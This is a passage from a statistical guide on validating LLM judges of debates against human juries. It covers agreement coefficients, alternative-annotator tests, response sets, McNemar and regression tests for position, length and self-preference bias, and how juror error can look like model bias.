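Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of debates on which one judge gives verdict $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between the verdicts, and quadratic weights make it proportional to the square of that distance. On a five-point scale, the penalty for mistaking a 1 for a 5 is four times the penalty for mistaking it for a 2 under linear weights, and sixteen times under quadratic weights.

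The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) had two model judges score the severity of errors on a nine-level scale. Across 60,568 records, kappa was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic weights. A laboratory should therefore choose the weights before it sees the scores and name them in its report. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used quadratic weights for the one ordered score its judge gave.

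For scores on a fine scale, an *intraclass correlation* measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the speeches. In the version that counts absolute agreement, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{speeches}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{speeches}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator is the variation due to some judges being stricter than others. A second version, which measures consistency, leaves this term out and so ignores differences in strictness. Software often offers both, and the first version is usually the right one for checking a model judge.

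*Kendall's tau* compares rankings, such as a league table of systems. It counts the pairs of systems that both judges put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs. If the model and the juries differ only on which system comes first and which second, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau doesn't show which places changed, so swapping the last two systems instead would also give 0.8, even though that swap may not matter to anyone. A variant called tau-b allows for ties.

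Alpha has an advantage when there are several jurors and some votes are missing, because it uses every pair of votes on the same debate and leaves out only the debates with a single vote. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3 on how competitive they made an election candidate seem. They supplied 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.76 when it took the order of the ratings into account and 0.48 when it treated them as unordered labels, because most ratings that differed were only one step apart.

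They then repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty in the 0.76. The 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 0.80 and a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. They argue that researchers should ask whether agreement is high enough for their purpose, because beating chance is far too low a standard.

The laboratory should compare the model with the juries' verdicts and calculate alpha among the jurors separately, rather than enter the model as a fourth juror and report one alpha for all four. Four judges make six pairs per debate, and only three include the model, so close agreement among the jurors could hide the model's disagreement with them all.

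### Why correlation can miss a constant shift

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't change if the same amount is added to every score in one set. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, points out that a judge can be consistently far too strict while its grades still correlate highly with human grades. Its evaluation therefore also reports the average gap between the judge's grades and the human ones, and kappa for the pass-or-fail decision.

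Suppose juries score five speeches 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of ten, and the model gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, even though the model scores every speech two points lower than the juries do. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 0.56.

A constant shift that favours one debater can change who wins. Suppose the juries' scores for A minus their scores for B are −3, −1, 1 and 3 in four debates, so A wins two. A model that gives the same scores but adds two points to A's each time would produce margins of −1, 1, 3 and 5, and A would win three. The model's margins correlate perfectly with the juries', but A's share of the wins rises from 50% to 75%.

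Correlation can also look good because some topics get higher scores than others. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers per prompt. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg checked whether picking the top-scoring answer for each prompt was a good way to choose.

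Across all answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But about three-quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, and found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

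Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs from the same prompt. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the gain achieved rose from 21% to 61% of the maximum. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget.

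A judge that names the winner of a debate compares the sides directly, so it avoids most of these ties. If a laboratory instead has its model score each speech separately and then compares the scores, it should calculate agreement on the winner within each debate, counting tied scores as half right if it would settle them with a coin toss.

Easy cases can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the other four answers. Debates against a very weak opponent would raise a model judge's raw agreement in the same way. The reference scores were imperfect, and results varied by judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible gain and Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19%. But for all five judges in that comparison, the correlation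 was higher across prompts than within them.

### What to report together

A laboratory should publish the full two-by-two table because no single coefficient measures every aspect of agreement. Readers can then use its four numbers to calculate kappa, alpha, AC1, PABAK and the overall shift, or to apply a different definition of chance agreement. If some debates were more likely to be sampled than others, the laboratory should also publish the weighted table and calculate its coefficients from that.

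Alongside the table, the laboratory should report raw agreement, one chance-corrected coefficient, and each judge's share of verdicts for A. Kappa is a sensible default for a choice of winner, because many readers know it and a judge that always names the favourite scores zero. The laboratory should choose the coefficient before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise, someone with the heavy-favourite table could report the 0.91 and leave out the 0.29. When one side wins most of the debates, the separate agreement figures for A and B are also worth reporting.

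For the invented example, the report would give the counts (132, 36, 21 and 111), raw agreement of 0.81, a kappa of 0.62, and the share of verdicts for A (56% from the model, 51% from the juries). Readers can see the five-point difference at a glance only from the two shares.

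## Comparing the model with the disagreement among humans

To judge whether a kappa of 0.62 is a good result, the invented laboratory needs to know how well its jurors agree with one another on the same debates. If two jurors agree at a kappa of 0.90, the model is missing verdicts that people find clear. If they agree at only 0.40, nobody should expect a model to do much better.

Model-human and human-human agreement should be measured on the same items. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a model judge labelled whether a chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced a claim after a user objected. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert on 320 responses, and 0.54 between that expert and a second one on 100 of them. These similar values hide a large gap on the 100 responses that both experts labelled. The experts gave the same label 69 times, and the judge matched their shared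 label in 31 of those cases (44.9%). Even if it sided with one expert or the other every time they differed, its average agreement with the two could not exceed 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. Most of the judge's mismatches involved fine distinctions, since it matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time when the four labels were merged into two.

### Leaving one juror out

Suppose that the juries in the invented example were unanimous on 210 of the 300 debates and split two to one on the other 90. The model sided with the jury on 186 of the unanimous debates and 57 of the split ones, which gives the familiar 243. Agreement then depends on who is compared with whom:

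| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A juror and the verdict of their own jury | 90% |
| The model and the jury's verdict | 81% |
| Two jurors on the same jury | 80% |
| The model and a single juror | 78.3% |

The model's 81% agreement with the majority verdict is slightly higher than the jurors' 80% agreement with each other, but this comparison favors the model. A majority is a more reliable target than one juror, because when one juror makes a mistake, the other two can outvote them. Comparing the model's 81% with the jurors' 90% agreement with the majority verdict favors the jurors, because each juror's own vote helped decide that verdict.

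We can compare the model fairly with a juror by measuring how often that juror agrees with each of the other two, and how often the model does. Averaged over all three jurors, the rate is 80% for the jurors and 78.3% for the model. The 1.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 1.8 points, so these debates don't show whether the model or a typical juror agrees more often with the other jurors.

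### The z-score rule in Judge's Verdict

The laboratory still has to decide how close is close enough. *Judge's Verdict* offers a simple rule. Three experts scored each of 1,994 chatbot answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing it with a reference answer, and 54 models did the same. Average kappa between two experts was 0.801. For each model, the researchers averaged its kappas with the three experts and calculated

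$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between experts. A model with $z$ between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". After a preliminary filter that required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, 23 models were human-like and four were super-consistent.

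Comparing the model with each expert separately is fair, but three experts form only three pairs, so $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is calculated from just three kappas and is unreliable. If those kappas were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a model at 0.79 would fall outside the human range, but if they were 0.74, 0.80 and 0.86, even a model at 0.76 would fall inside it. Scoring more answers wouldn't fix this, because there would still be only three pairs.

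The labels are also sensitive to small changes in method. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while Bagel-34B counts as super-consistent with 0.804, apparently because the human average used for comparison varied by model. When the researchers raised the threshold from 1 to 1.5, all four super-consistent models became human-like. Their kappas ranged from 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the experts' 0.801.

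### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out comparison into a formal test of whether a model may replace human raters. It works as follows:

1. At least three people judge a random set of 50 to 100 items, and the model judges the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each item, that person's score is the share of the remaining people whose verdict they match. The model gets a score in the same way.
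3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person ($\rho^f$) and the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
4. Because the model is cheaper, it may do slightly worse. The researcher chooses a margin $\varepsilon$ for this. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
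5. A paired t-test checks the null hypothesis that $\rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 5 for each person.
6. Running several tests raises the risk of a false positive, and these tests depend on one another, because each person helps to set the standard for the rest. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure adjusts for both, keeping the expected share of false rejections at or below 5%.
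7. The *winning rate* is the share of people for whom the test still rejects the null hypothesis. If it is at least 0.5, the model may replace human raters.

The t-test needs at least 30 items, and Calderon and colleagues suggest a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for smaller samples. With a margin of 0.1, models that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items. The published code accepts two human raters instead of three, but then a single person serves as the standard in each comparison.

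Suppose the same three jurors had judged all 300 debates in the invented example and had dissented equally often. For each juror, the model scores at least as high as the juror on 92% of debates, and the juror scores at least as high as the model on 93.7%. With a margin of 0.1, the model's figure must be significantly above 83.7%. It is for all three jurors (p < 0.001 for each), so the model's winning rate is 1. With no margin the model would fail, because it would have to be significantly better than the jurors.

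The result therefore depends on the choice of margin, and the suggested values reflect the cost of using people, not how much harm a wrong verdict does. With a margin of 0.2 and enough data, a model could trail an expert by 19 points and still pass. A laboratory should fix the margin in advance and explain its choice.

In the original experiments, the task most like judging a debate was the expert comparison of chatbots in MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time, slightly more than the 66% agreement between pairs of experts. Someone relying on this unfair comparison would have approved GPT-4o. Yet none of the six models passed the test, even with a margin of 0.2. This may be partly because only about two experts judged each pair of answers, which makes the scores noisy. The models are also long out of date.

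### When every debate has different jurors

When a laboratory spreads its votes over many jurors, it has no fixed group of three to test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this case. The test resamples the items many times, draws three human verdicts for each item and replaces one of the three with the model's. For each resample, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one. The model passes if there is 95% confidence that it raises disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by less than 10%.

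This standard is stricter than the margin of 0.1 in the earlier test. In the invented example, alpha among the jurors is about 0.60, so the permitted fall is 0.04, whereas the earlier test would have allowed about 0.13. Replacing one juror with the model lowers alpha by about 0.02, but the standard error is roughly 0.03, so the model would probably fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often sufficient. With the best of several prompts for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Results depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on judgements of persuasiveness. On that task, adding a model with the default prompt lowered alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. This suggests that models may be poor at judging which debater people find persuasive.

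They recommend the test only when alpha among the people is at least 0.2. The permitted loss grows as people disagree more, and in simulations a model answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

### What passing does not show

Both tests use the other humans as the standard, so neither can detect an error that the model shares with them. If all the jurors favour fluent speakers, a model with the same bias will match them better than one that ignores fluency. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for a choice between categories, the best possible judge in their test is one that always predicts the majority vote, and it would score perfectly even if the majority was wrong.

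Some evidence suggests that passing goes with accuracy when people are mostly right. Omar and colleagues had true labels for one set of images, on which individual people were 94% accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This pattern may not hold for debates, which people often misjudge.

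A model can pass the alternative annotator test, or have high agreement with humans, and still lean towards one side. The model in the invented example passes the test easily despite its five-point shift towards A.

A model can also pass a pooled test while fitting some groups of people poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues tested the models against each of 13 demographic groups, only one passed with every group. The other three failed with Latinx raters.

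### Measuring a model in numbers of people

Another way to use human disagreement is to estimate how many human judges a model can replace. Tang and Qu (2026) did this for grammar tests in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Each test item is a *minimal pair*, two sentences with one grammatical difference, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. Benchmark authors ask native speakers to confirm which one.

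Tang and Qu took 348 English pairs, each with about 20 human judges, and repeatedly drew panels of one, three and five people. They scored these panels and three recent models against the majority of the remaining people, so that the panels and models were compared with the same target. They also measured how many bad labels each panel or model caught. A label counted as bad if at most half of the remaining people chose the intended sentence.

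| Judge | Agreement with the remaining people | Bad labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |

Each model was equivalent to more than five people when measured by agreement, but caught fewer bad labels than one person did. Only 19 of the 348 pairs had bad labels when all the judges were counted, so high agreement was as easy to reach as in debates with a heavy favourite. One person caught more bad labels partly by raising more false alarms. Only 16% of the pairs that one person flagged had bad labels, compared with 21% to 36% for the models. A score that combines bad labels caught and false alarms still put all three models below one person. With so few bad labels, the differences are uncertain, and Tang and Qu's preregistered comparison with a three-person panel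 was inconclusive. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models did better than they had on the 348 pairs, catching 38% to 46% of bad labels, while one person caught 50%.

The models also tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Tang and Qu gave the pairs to ten smaller language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main model judge had flagged than on those it had accepted. The gap for pairs flagged by one person was 13.7 points. Using one model to clean the test therefore removed items that would have revealed other models' mistakes.

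A model that judges debates between models could have the same problem and miss faults that the debaters also miss. Overall agreement may not reveal this. A laboratory can learn more by comparing the model with a left-out juror only on debates where the jury's verdict is surprising, such as the few that a heavy favourite loses.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

The disagreements discussed so far arise because two judges see a debate differently. Judges may also disagree when they both see a debate as a close call but break the tie differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater finds several ratings reasonable but the instructions require choosing one.

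They recommend asking for a *response set*, which contains every verdict the rater finds reasonable. Consider one debate, read by many jurors and judged many times by two models:

| Judge | Only A reasonable | Either reasonable | Only B reasonable | Forced choice, A–B | Accepts A | Accepts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors, who pick B when torn | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60–40 | 100% | 40% |
| Model X, which picks A when torn | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100–0 | 100% | 40% |
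| Model Y, never torn | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60–40 | 60% | 40% |

X's response sets match the jurors', while Y rejects A outright in 40% of its runs, which no juror does. Forced choices nevertheless make Y look perfect and X look poor. The response-set method takes the differences between each model and the jurors in the last two columns, squares them and adds them up, which gives 0 for X and 0.16 for Y. A model's score is the average of this figure over all the debates, and lower is better.

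Guerdan and colleagues proved that nobody can recover response sets from forced choices alone unless raters have instructions for choosing when several answers are reasonable. They also tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected for their agreement with forced human choices performed up to 30% worse than judges selected using response sets. In one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

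The size of this effect in practice is uncertain because the datasets had only forced choices from people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore simulated the human response sets under a range of assumptions about how often people would accept more than one answer. They did measure the models' response sets. When a model had called a summary not fluent, the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

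In the invented example, 33 of the 57 discordant pairs come from juries that split two to one. Some of these are probably close debates in which either verdict is defensible, but a split vote doesn't prove this, because all three jurors may have been certain. To find out, the laboratory can ask jurors who have named a winner whether the other verdict would also have been reasonable. It needn't ask about every debate, since in Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

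If jurors would have accepted most of the model's discordant verdicts, few of them are plain errors. The model can still favour one side, however. If it gives every close debate to A, it raises A's share of the wins without ever naming an unreasonable winner. Guerdan and colleagues' preferred remedy is to add an option such as "tie", with clear instructions on when to use it. The laboratory could offer this option to both the jurors and the model, and count each tie as half a win for each side.

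## Testing for bias in paired verdicts

A laboratory tests whether a model leans towards one side by comparing its verdict with the jury's on each debate and checking whether the model picks the same side in most of the disagreements.

### The overall shift and McNemar's test

For debate $i$, let $M_i$ be 1 if the model names A and 0 if it names B, and let $J_i$ record the jury's verdict in the same way. The difference $D_i = M_i - J_i$ is 1 if only the model names A, −1 if only the jury does, and 0 if they agree. The overall shift, $\delta$, is the average of $D_i$ over every debate on the list. If only the model names A in $b$ of the $n$ sampled debates, and only the jury does in $c$ of them, the estimate is

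$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{36-21}{300} = 0.05$$

The 243 agreements each contribute zero, so only the 57 discordant pairs show which way the model leans. The agreements affect the size of the shift, because they count towards $n$. The same 57 discordant pairs among 3,000 debates would mean a shift of half a point. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - \hat{\delta}^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 - 0.0025}{300}} = 0.025$$

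The 95% interval is therefore 5 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or 0.1 to 9.9 points. Treating the 56% and the 51% as results from two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 4.1 points, because that calculation leaves out how often the model and the jury agree on the same debate.

*McNemar's test* assumes that, without a lean, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. It gives the probability that 57 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 36 to 21. The usual approximation, $(b-c)^2/(b+c) = 225/57 = 3.95$, gives p = 0.047, while an exact calculation gives p = 0.06. A compromise, the mid-p version, counts the observed split at half weight and gives p = 0.048. After simulations with 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for small samples, together with the Bonett–Price interval. This interval is calculated after adding one discordant pair of each kind, and here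 it runs from 0.01 to 9.9 points.

This result is inconclusive, because whether it is significant depends on the version of the test. If one of the 36 juries had named A instead of B, even the approximate p-value would have been 0.06. The interval is also too wide to act on. A shift of 0.1 points would barely change the model's 56% for A, but with a shift of 9.9 points juries would give A only 46%, which puts B ahead. More jury verdicts would narrow the interval.

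If judges may declare a draw, the *Stuart–Maxwell test* replaces McNemar's. It checks whether the model gives each of the three verdicts as often as the juries do, and with two verdicts it reduces to McNemar's test. In the earlier example, juries named A in 120 debates, B in 120 and a draw in 60, while the model named each side in 150 and never declared a draw. Counting draws as half a win, both give A 50%, so there is no overall shift towards either side. But because the model never declares a draw, the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is 60 if the disagreements are evenly balanced between A and B, and anything above 6 is significant at the 5% level.

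### Shifts that differ between kinds of debate

Write $\delta_g$ for the average of $D_i$ over debates of kind $g$. The differential shift between two kinds is $\delta_g - \delta_h$. Suppose that A made the longer speeches in half of the 300 debates and B in the other half:

| Longer speeches by | Debates | Only model names A | Only jury names A | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 24 | 9 | 10 points |
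| B | 150 | 12 | 12 | 0 points |
| Total | 300 | 36 | 21 | 5 points |

The differential shift is 10 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 19.7. Its standard error is 5.0, twice that of the overall shift, because each half contains only 150 debates and the difference combines the errors of both. These figures fit a model that favours A by five points in every debate and whoever speaks longer by another five, with the two biases cancelling in the second half.

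A preference for length can also disappear from the overall figure. If the model leaned ten points towards the longer speaker and had no other bias, the shift would be +10 in one half and −10 in the other, or zero overall. A's total share of the wins would be right, but the model would still be favouring longer speakers. Conversely, a bias that appears in the overall figure can leave a comparison between subjects unaffected. If the laboratory wants to know whether A does better on science than on policy, a five-point lean towards A on both subjects cancels out, and only a shift that differs between them distorts the comparison.

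A regression can separate several influences at once:

$$D_i = \alpha + \beta_L L_i + \beta_F F_i + \sum_k \gamma_k S_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

$L_i$ is the logarithm of A's word count divided by B's, so it is zero when the speeches are equally long. $F_i$ is ½ if A spoke first and −½ if B did, so $\beta_F$ is how much the shift towards A rises when A opens rather than B. The $S_{ik}$ terms are for tournaments, where "A" and "B" are seats that different systems can fill. $S_{ik}$ is 1 if system $k$ has seat A, −1 if it has seat B and 0 if it isn't in the debate. One system is left out as the baseline. With only two systems in fixed seats, the laboratory drops these terms, and $\alpha$ is the shift towards A when speeches are equally long and speaking order is balanced.

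*Clustered* standard errors account for the links between debates that share a topic or a juror, which ordinary standard errors do not. The laboratory can cluster by both topic and juror by entering each of the 900 votes as a separate row and subtracting that vote, instead of the jury's verdict, from the model's verdict. The coefficients then describe the shift relative to individual votes, which can differ from the shift relative to majorities. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few topics or jurors.

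Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a similar regression to study people. Each of 369 participants read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to be wordier, full of jargon, logically flawed or anchored to facts from its opening. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so that the effect of the style wouldn't depend on who was right. Their predictor was 1 if the rewritten side was A, −1 if it was B and 0 if neither was rewritten. On average, rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

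That interval is probably too narrow because the analysis treats the verdicts as independent even though they came from 68 debates about four stories. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so a typical rewrite might have less effect.

When a laboratory records speech length without controlling it, longer speeches may differ from shorter ones in other ways. If they also contain more evidence, and the model gives evidence more weight than the juries do, $\beta_L$ will be positive even if length itself has no effect.

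### Probes that need no human verdicts

The laboratory can test for some biases without a jury by changing something that shouldn't affect the winner, running the judge again and counting the verdicts that change.

The most common test swaps the order of the two sides. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped pairs of answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while MiniMax models changed 11.7% to 14.7%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts, but these results don't show that a more capable judge is safe to use without the test.

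A judge can change its verdicts when the speaking order changes without favouring either position overall. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 debates in both orders and the winner changes in 44. If the judge chose the first speaker both times in 22 of them and the second speaker both times in the other 22, it is unstable but has no overall preference. If the split is 40 to 4, it strongly favours the first speaker. McNemar's test applies to these counts too. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 48% of Swahili items, yet its position bias was within the study's acceptable range.

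Running the judge twice on debates in the same order shows how many verdicts change at random, but it doesn't detect position bias. Norman and colleagues found position bias above 0.10 in two commercial judges with test-retest reliability above 0.95. The laboratory can easily cancel a constant preference for either position by running every debate in both orders and counting a changed verdict as half a win for each side.

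If the second speaker replies to the first and the laboratory has randomised who opens, the laboratory can instead compare A's share of the wins when A speaks first with its share when A speaks second. The gap may include both a real advantage, such as having the last word, and bias in the judge. $\beta_F$ compares this gap with the one in the juries' verdicts to show how far the model differs from people. The laboratory should also randomise which answer each system defends, so that a judge that favours "yes" helps A about as often as it hurts A.

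To test for length bias, the laboratory can pad one side's speeches with text that adds nothing. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the measured bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. *BabelJudge* measured 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi for the same judge. Norman and colleagues found less than 0.011 in all 21 of their judges. The studies define the bias differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the *BabelJudge* results are a reason to test a judge in the language in which it will be used. Length can also distort tests for other biases, so for those tests *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

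Letting a second model criticise a judge's verdicts may make them less consistent when the answers swap places. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model judge pairs of chatbot answers and then discuss its verdict with a critic they had encouraged to disagree. Before the discussion, the judge kept 77.2% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. After one round of discussion, it kept between 59.4% and 75.4%, depending on the critic.

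### Length and self-preference compared with people

Padding shows whether a model rewards empty words, but people may reward them too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reported a preference for length of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people in judgements of spoken dialogues. People therefore shared most of the models' preference, and a regression on the model-minus-jury difference would pick up only the excess, about 4.4 points. That excess is the right measure for predicting what juries would decide, but it understates the problem if the laboratory wants to know which debater is right. The same study found that people slightly preferred the second position (1.76%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the first (4.74%).

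Length can also make a judge less accurate without making it favor either side. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models with plain instructions handled short arguments from online debates better than long ones. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step reduced the problem. In paired verdicts, the model and jury would disagree more often on long debates, but the disagreements would not favor either side, so $\beta_L$ could be zero. The laboratory can detect this effect by using the regression to predict whether the model and jury disagree, regardless of direction.

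*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is the hardest of these biases to test without an outside standard. If a judge made by A's developer prefers A, the reason may be that A is better. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. But the other judges may also be biased, so a human jury at least provides a standard from outside the models.

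*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling answers as the judge's own or another model's can bias verdicts in both directions. These labels are easy to remove, and swapping them is a useful way to test whether they affect the verdict. Even without labels, a judge may still favour a familiar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) changes the style of the answers as part of an attempt to reduce self-preference.

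In the invented example, $\alpha$ would include self-preference and anything else that tilts the model's verdicts towards A. If A and the judge come from the same developer, the laboratory can run a judge from an unrelated developer on the same 300 transcripts and compare both judges with the existing jury verdicts. If the second judge shows no shift, self-preference becomes a more likely explanation, though the two judges may differ in other ways. If the second judge leans just as far towards A, the cause is probably some feature of A's speeches that helps A with both models or hurts A with the jurors.

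### High agreement and false findings

Many researchers run statistical tests on a model judge's verdicts alone once it has passed the usual agreement check. Suppose two debaters, A and B, are equally good, and juries would name each the winner in half of their debates. The model matches the juries on 95% of debates and names A in the other 5%, where the juries chose B. Kappa is 0.90, which most papers would call almost perfect. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference between A and B only 5% of the time, but a test of the model's verdicts would find one about 40% of the time with 300 debates and 99% of the time with 2,000.

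Arawjo simulated groups with the same true scores, so any significant difference between them was a false positive. The judge's bias could differ between groups, but would have cancelled out if it were the same in every group. The tests used the judge's scores without correction. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was high, at about 0.80 to 0.90 on weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation. The false-positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

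Random errors explain this pattern. A judge that makes many of them has low agreement with people, and the errors also make its bias hard to distinguish from chance. When the judge makes fewer random errors, agreement rises, but a bias of the same size produces a statistically significant result. Only nearly perfect agreement rules out a bias of that size.

For two-way verdicts, the false-positive rate fell as kappa rose, but it was still about 37% in one setting with a kappa of 0.81. That figure depends on the size of the simulated bias, the noise and the number of items, so another judge with the same kappa could have a different rate. The largest bias in the main simulations was 0.30 standard deviations, or 15 percentage points for evenly split verdicts, which is three times the shift in the invented example.

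The problem also appeared with real scores. Arawjo took 860 student essays on four topics, for which trained raters had given similar average scores (p = 0.47). In a sample of the essays, the average score from six model judges agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. But the models overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, and their scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Bias can also hide a real difference. In a constructed example, a new version of a writing tool was 1.5 points better out of 25, but a judge that rewarded length scored its shorter texts 0.08 points lower than the old version's.

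The model chose A in 56% of the invented laboratory's 2,000 verdicts, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. A test against 50% gives a p-value below one in a million. This is strong evidence that the model chooses A more often than B, but it isn't evidence about whether juries would. Arawjo therefore recommends using human verdicts to correct the model's results, no matter how high the agreement is.

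### When juror error looks like model bias

Suppose A deserves to win 70% of debates, the model is always right, and the juries make random mistakes in 15% of debates. The juries give A

$$0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.64$$

The perfect model gives A 70% of the verdicts, so it appears to favour A by six points. In 300 debates, the expected split of discordant pairs is about 31 to 14, and McNemar's test would usually indicate bias. This false result becomes more likely as the number of debates increases.

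The cause is the same pull towards an even split that random errors exert on a model's totals. If A deserves a share $q$ of the wins, and the juries and the model make independent random errors at rates $e$ and $m$, the expected shift is

$$(2q - 1)(e - m)$$

No shift appears if the contest is even or if the model and the juries make the same number of errors. A model that makes more errors than the juries appears to lean towards the weaker side.

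Suppose that all 57 disagreements in the invented example were random mistakes by the juries. The model names A in 56% of debates, so it should also name A in about 56% of the disagreements, a split of roughly 32 to 25. A perfect model would then show a shift of 2.3 points, almost half of the five observed. Chance could easily explain the difference between that split and the actual one of 36 to 21 (p is about 0.3), so McNemar's borderline result is even weaker evidence against the model than it first seemed.

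Juror error can look like a differential shift in the same way. If the longer speaker deserves to win 70% of debates and juries pick the wrong winner in 15% of them, a perfect model will appear to favour the longer speaker by six percentage points.

Jurors may also be biased. If they favour the first speaker and the model doesn't, the regression will make the model appear to favour the second. In Liu and colleagues' study, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with that side first in two stories and second in the other two. Some stories were much harder than others, so differences in difficulty may explain part or all of the 22-point gap.

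Putting a second, independent jury on some of the debates helps to measure random error. If both juries err at rate $e$, they agree on a share $a = 1 - 2e(1-e)$ of debates, so

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

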